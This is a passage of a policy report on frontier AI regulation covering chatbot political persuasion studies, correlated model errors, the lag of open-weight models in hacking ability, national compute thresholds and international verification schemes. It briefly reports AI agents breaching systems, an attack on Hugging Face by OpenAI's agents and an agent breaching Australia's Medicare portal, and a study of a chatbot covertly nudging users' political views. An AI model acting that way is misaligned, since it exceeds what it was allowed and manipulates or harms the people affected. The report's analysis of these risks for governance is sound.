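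The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. Those who did were not much more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues used mild instructions and did not train a model for this purpose, so a determined company might be more effective.

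Even one point could matter in a close election. If 400,000 of a million voters used the chatbot and the effect on their votes really were one point, the margin would move by 8,000 votes. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people's views are firmer. The calculation includes how many voters use the chatbot but not how much compute was used to train it.

Model size has some effect on persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that written messages from frontier models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of the size or smaller. The same group then studied conversations between 76,977 people and 19 models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They estimated that ten times more training compute made a model about 1.6 points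 more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also made a small model more persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, shifted people's views by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 drafts for each reply, the effect rose to about 9 points, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the small model didn't achieve this alone.

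A separate test of open persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues offers a cleaner example. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU's threshold. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven frontier models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found Claude models the most persuasive. There is therefore little reason to start from training compute when trying to protect elections.

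### Many institutions failing together

If many banks rely on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once, and the earlier calculation showed that even a small correlation can badly strain a compensation fund. Using different models may offer less protection than people expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, which 349 open models answered, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they had nothing obvious in common. These percentages measure how often two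 models make the same mistake once both are wrong, whereas the correlation r in the earlier formula would also depend on how often both are wrong at the same time.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring by 20 employers, who each used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the employers used one model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none, still far more than the 0.3 percent (0.75^20) expected if the employers had ranked applicants independently.

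The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, named reliance on a few AI providers and correlated behaviour in markets among its main concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. These are projections, and there seems to be no known case of a shared language model causing a financial crisis.

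The most accurate models make the most similar errors, which is a reason to monitor the most advanced ones. But a small model that 500 banks use to screen loans is a bigger systemic risk than a very large one that three banks are trying out. Regulators need to know how many institutions depend on a model and what they use it for. Only measures of reach, such as the EU's count of business users, come close to providing that information.

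### How far behind the smaller models are

For hacking, and perhaps for biology, capability matters more, so the case for a threshold depends on how long only the most advanced models have an ability.

| What the test measured | Source | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
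| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 months |
| Attacks on a simulated network, mid-2026 | AISI | Nearly 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the gap in hacking had been six to ten months. At least one other test suggests a longer gap in general capability. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models*, Kimi K2.5 did worse than xAI's Grok 4 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

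Many open-weight models are so large that they need a rack of specialised chips, which a gang could rent but a teenager probably couldn't afford. However, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release.

Yet many leading open-weight models were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, about the same as Grok 4, which took nearly 90 times as much compute according to a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the threshold but scores no more than 126. The EU therefore presumes that GPT-4 poses systemic risk but does not presume this of Kimi K2.5, though the Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 as a systemic-risk model.

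According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its job. If so, other companies can probably learn to do the same.

### What four to seven months are worth

Critics of thresholds conclude that the rules achieve very little. A government can make OpenAI test a model, add safeguards and limit who can use its hacking capabilities, but six months later anyone can download a similar model from a company that did none of this. Even the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't yet cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

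Open-weight models would lag behind the frontier even without a law regulating the largest models, because the leading companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. Such a law adds something only if it stops thieves from taking a frontier model, a developer from publishing one too early, or criminals from misusing one through the company's own service, since any of these could eliminate the lag.

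AISI draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. It describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. The value of that time depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose an organisation repairs its flaws at a steady rate, with an average wait of three months. After a six-month head start, about 14 percent of the flaws remain. If the average wait is a year, 61 percent remain.

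Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes this as evidence that open models can protect people on a large scale. A critic in a Next Web article replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. The same objection applies to the resilience position.

The two conclusions are compatible for some harms. Six months may be enough to update most browsers, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. A delay would still postpone the biological danger, but defenses might not be ready when it ended.

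Better data on repairs would help most in judging how useful the delay is. Governments could ask hospitals, banks and utilities how long they take to fix software flaws that frontier models find, and compare those that had early access to the models with those that didn't. If they fix most of the flaws within six months, and early access is the reason, the threshold is worthwhile. If most of the flaws remain after a year, the money would be better spent on the hospitals' computer departments.

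Records of attacks could show whether the lag holds criminals back, but investigators would have to identify the model used in each attack, which they often can't do now. If one type of attack became much more common soon after an open-weight model could carry it out, that would suggest attackers had been waiting for such a model. If there were no jump, attackers may already have been using closed models, or something other than AI capability may have been limiting them.

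How the followers catch up also matters. If they train on the outputs of frontier models, rules requiring developers to detect and block this could lengthen the lag. Such rules would do little if the followers catch up through their own research.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its earlier results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months, counted back from its announcement in August, puts it at about the level of the best models just before those jumps. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview by early 2027, open-weight models will have caught up in less than a year, even in the abilities that alarmed governments most.

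## How other countries draw the line, and whether common rules are possible

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview in the coming months, it will probably come from China, and people in Seoul, London or São Paulo will be able to download it as soon as people in Beijing can. These governments therefore have to decide what to demand of foreign companies' models. South Korea has set a compute threshold, while Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil have not.

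### South Korea's three criteria

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, together with a decree that supplies the details. It places safety duties on "high-performance" AI. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the criteria:

- training took more than 10^26 FLOP;
- the model uses state-of-the-art technology;
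- it could have a broad impact on fundamental rights.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January the Korean government believed no model anywhere met these criteria. But CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all from 2025, above 10^26 FLOP. Either officials distrusted the estimates or they thought the models failed another criterion. The government doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

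The developer of a high-performance model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, and monitor it for accidents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the clause that lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,300. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.004 percent of revenue. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

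Korea uses compute to select models, but it uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies may need a representative in the country to answer for them. The thresholds are total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users.

*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, called the compute threshold blunt and recommended basing oversight on how systems perform. Some Korean legislators want to let the state also bring models under the law by designation if they seriously threaten national security or public safety, much as the European Commission can. Their bill is one of nine amendment bills that Ahn (안, 2026) counted between June 22 and August 3 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. In November the president's AI strategy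 council decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, as Kim (김, 2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

### Countries without a threshold

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance. It said it wanted the law to both promote AI and reassure the public, because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Japan's more detailed guidelines for business are also non-binding.

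The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection, product safety and online safety, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In September a government spokesperson said ministers should not assume this would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier models. He argued that a British law could achieve little while the United States and China dominate frontier development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He also said it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

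The leading American companies still sell their models in the EU, under stricter rules than Britain was considering, although a developer could give up Britain's market of about 70 million potential customers more easily than the EU's 450 million. British customers lost Claude Fable 5 in June because of an American export order, which no British law could have prevented.

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that recommend against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that India should generally put innovation ahead of restraint. In the university white paper *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) explain why frontier models may be the wrong starting point for the country. They reject both copying America's most expensive training programmes and relying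 permanently on foreign AI. They want public services to define each task first, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then use the smallest model that does it reliably. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover few, if any, of these smaller models, although a faulty model could still mislead millions of farmers or patients.

Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill, number 2338, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would ban some uses of AI and impose duties on high-risk ones. It would also require developers of general-purpose systems to assess whether their systems pose systemic risk, but it sets no compute threshold. Its stated aims are to protect fundamental rights and encourage responsible innovation.

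| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-impact capabilities, presumed from compute, or designation | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force, enforceable since August |
| California and New York | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports | California in force; New York starts in January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law |
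| United States, federal | Classified tests of hacking ability | Not public | Voluntary government access before release | Order in force; bills pending |
| China | Possible influence on public opinion; emotional companionship | For companions, launch, or 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, among others | Security assessment, filing | In force |
| South Korea | Compute, advanced technology and broad impact | 10^26 FLOP | Risk management, monitoring for accidents | In force, most fines deferred |
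| Japan | None for large models | None | Cooperation with government policy | In force, without fines |
| United Kingdom | Existing laws on particular uses | None for models | Those in existing laws; voluntary testing | No general AI law |
| India | Existing laws on particular uses | None for models | Those in existing laws; voluntary guidelines | No general AI law |
| Brazil | Risky uses; systemic risk | No compute figure | Risk assessment, safeguards | Senate passed the bill in 2024; still not law in mid-2026 |

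### Agreement on paper

CSIS found more agreement than the table suggests. It compared nine frameworks: six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All nine include the same four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the model's dangers, and takes steps to reduce them.

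The frameworks differ on which models and harms these measures apply to, and on how quickly companies must report incidents. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California normally allows 15 days.

Requiring outside testing is also contentious. California's legislators added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators also dropped one. Illinois kept its audit requirement. The EU's code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

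CSIS attributes the agreement largely to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part in the American and European debates. Bommasani, for instance, worked on both the EU's code and California's report. This overlap makes the four measures weaker evidence of a global consensus. Six of the nine frameworks come from one country, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were absent.

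In a wider survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting in the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. As of July 30, only the EU legally required a developer to have its model evaluated. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so most take effect only once someone has misused AI.

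### How a model crosses a border

A developer can sell access to a model from servers in another country, and a local company can build the model into its own product. If the parameters are public, anyone can download them. Korea's rule on representatives gives the country some control over a company that sells access, but not over a downloaded copy.

A model can also cause damage in a country where it isn't available. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, and no limit on which models Australians may use would have prevented it.

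Strict rules in one place may protect people elsewhere, because developers usually train one model for every market. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about how far this protection extends. One view is that only the paperwork changes between markets, so a company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing view is that the EU's code requires safeguards in the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each country. Both views can be true. A model trained to refuse to help with pathogens will refuse in Kenya as well as in France, but a confidential report to the AI Office does not help Kenya's regulator.

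The country where a developer is based can also cut off other countries' access to the developer's models. Ha Jung-woo, who runs Korea's AI strategy council day to day, warned in August that American export controls on the best models could return at any time, and argued that Korea must therefore keep building its own (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

### A shared threshold with inspectors

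Supporters of common rules want countries to agree on a compute threshold and check one another's compliance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how this could work. Each country would first require companies to give notice of large training runs and assess their risks. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then check that national regulators were doing their job. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

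The threat is credible because so few companies can make those chips. Belfield notes that many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could look for undeclared training by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with a secret training run might not respond in time.

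*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for dangerous training. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry that tracks each chip from factory to owner, and controls on production and export.

Supporters of banning training above a compute threshold disagree on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, but only four give a figure, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25, which would ban training that the EU permits under conditions.

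Some limits are much lower because inspectors need a margin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and cover any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their peak speed, 16 of those chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so cheating with a cluster small enough to escape the rules would be very slow. However, the agreement would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

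### Doubts about consent and verification

Many critics doubt that the most important countries would ever sign an international agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that no such agreement can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. They also cite a Chatham House study that predicts real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists.

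Checking compute would be difficult even with the political will to do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's rules, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on figures that companies report themselves. Some of the hardware needed for independent checks is not ready.

Better training methods make training runs easier to hide. At half their peak speed, about 2,600 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, about 260 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after 2.1 years. At MIRI's lower estimate of a 16-fold yearly fall, the number of chips needed would drop to that level in ten months. Inspectors can probably find a data centre with thousands of chips by its electricity use, but 260 chips fit in about 33 servers, which a company could put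 in an ordinary server room. Belfield accepts that significant improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling.

This objection is strongest against a permanent ban on a particular ability. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs could still give governments early notice of new dangers, because those runs need so many chips and so much power that they are hard to hide.

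### Where the talks stand

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which makes binding rules. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence each year. The other is a global dialogue among governments, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's members in February 2026.

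On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That is very little time, given that governments needed about a year just to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work after promising them in September 2024.

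Smaller groups can move faster. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. Twenty signed the Seoul commitments, but CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B− for keeping them and other leading developers a C or worse.

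The European Commission wants a wider agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, and to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their compute and test results. The EU could start building that capacity now, without waiting for the US or China.

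### How to tell whether common rules work

Governments could test verification before they sign a treaty. Volunteers could hide 20 training runs among the normal work of several data centres, and inspectors could try to find them. If the inspectors missed half, a treaty would mainly restrain countries that intended to comply anyway. Even if they found all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

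Shared alerts are easier to measure. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. If affected governments inside the agreement hear of later incidents within days, while those outside it still wait months, the alerts are working. Testers could also buy access to the same model in several countries and check whether its safeguards are equally strong.

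The hardest test of common rules is whether they delay dangerous abilities outside the countries that adopt them. Researchers could measure how long open-weight models from non-members take to match the members' best closed models at hacking. If that lag stays at about six months, the agreement may have made its members' companies safer, but it will not have given defenders more time.
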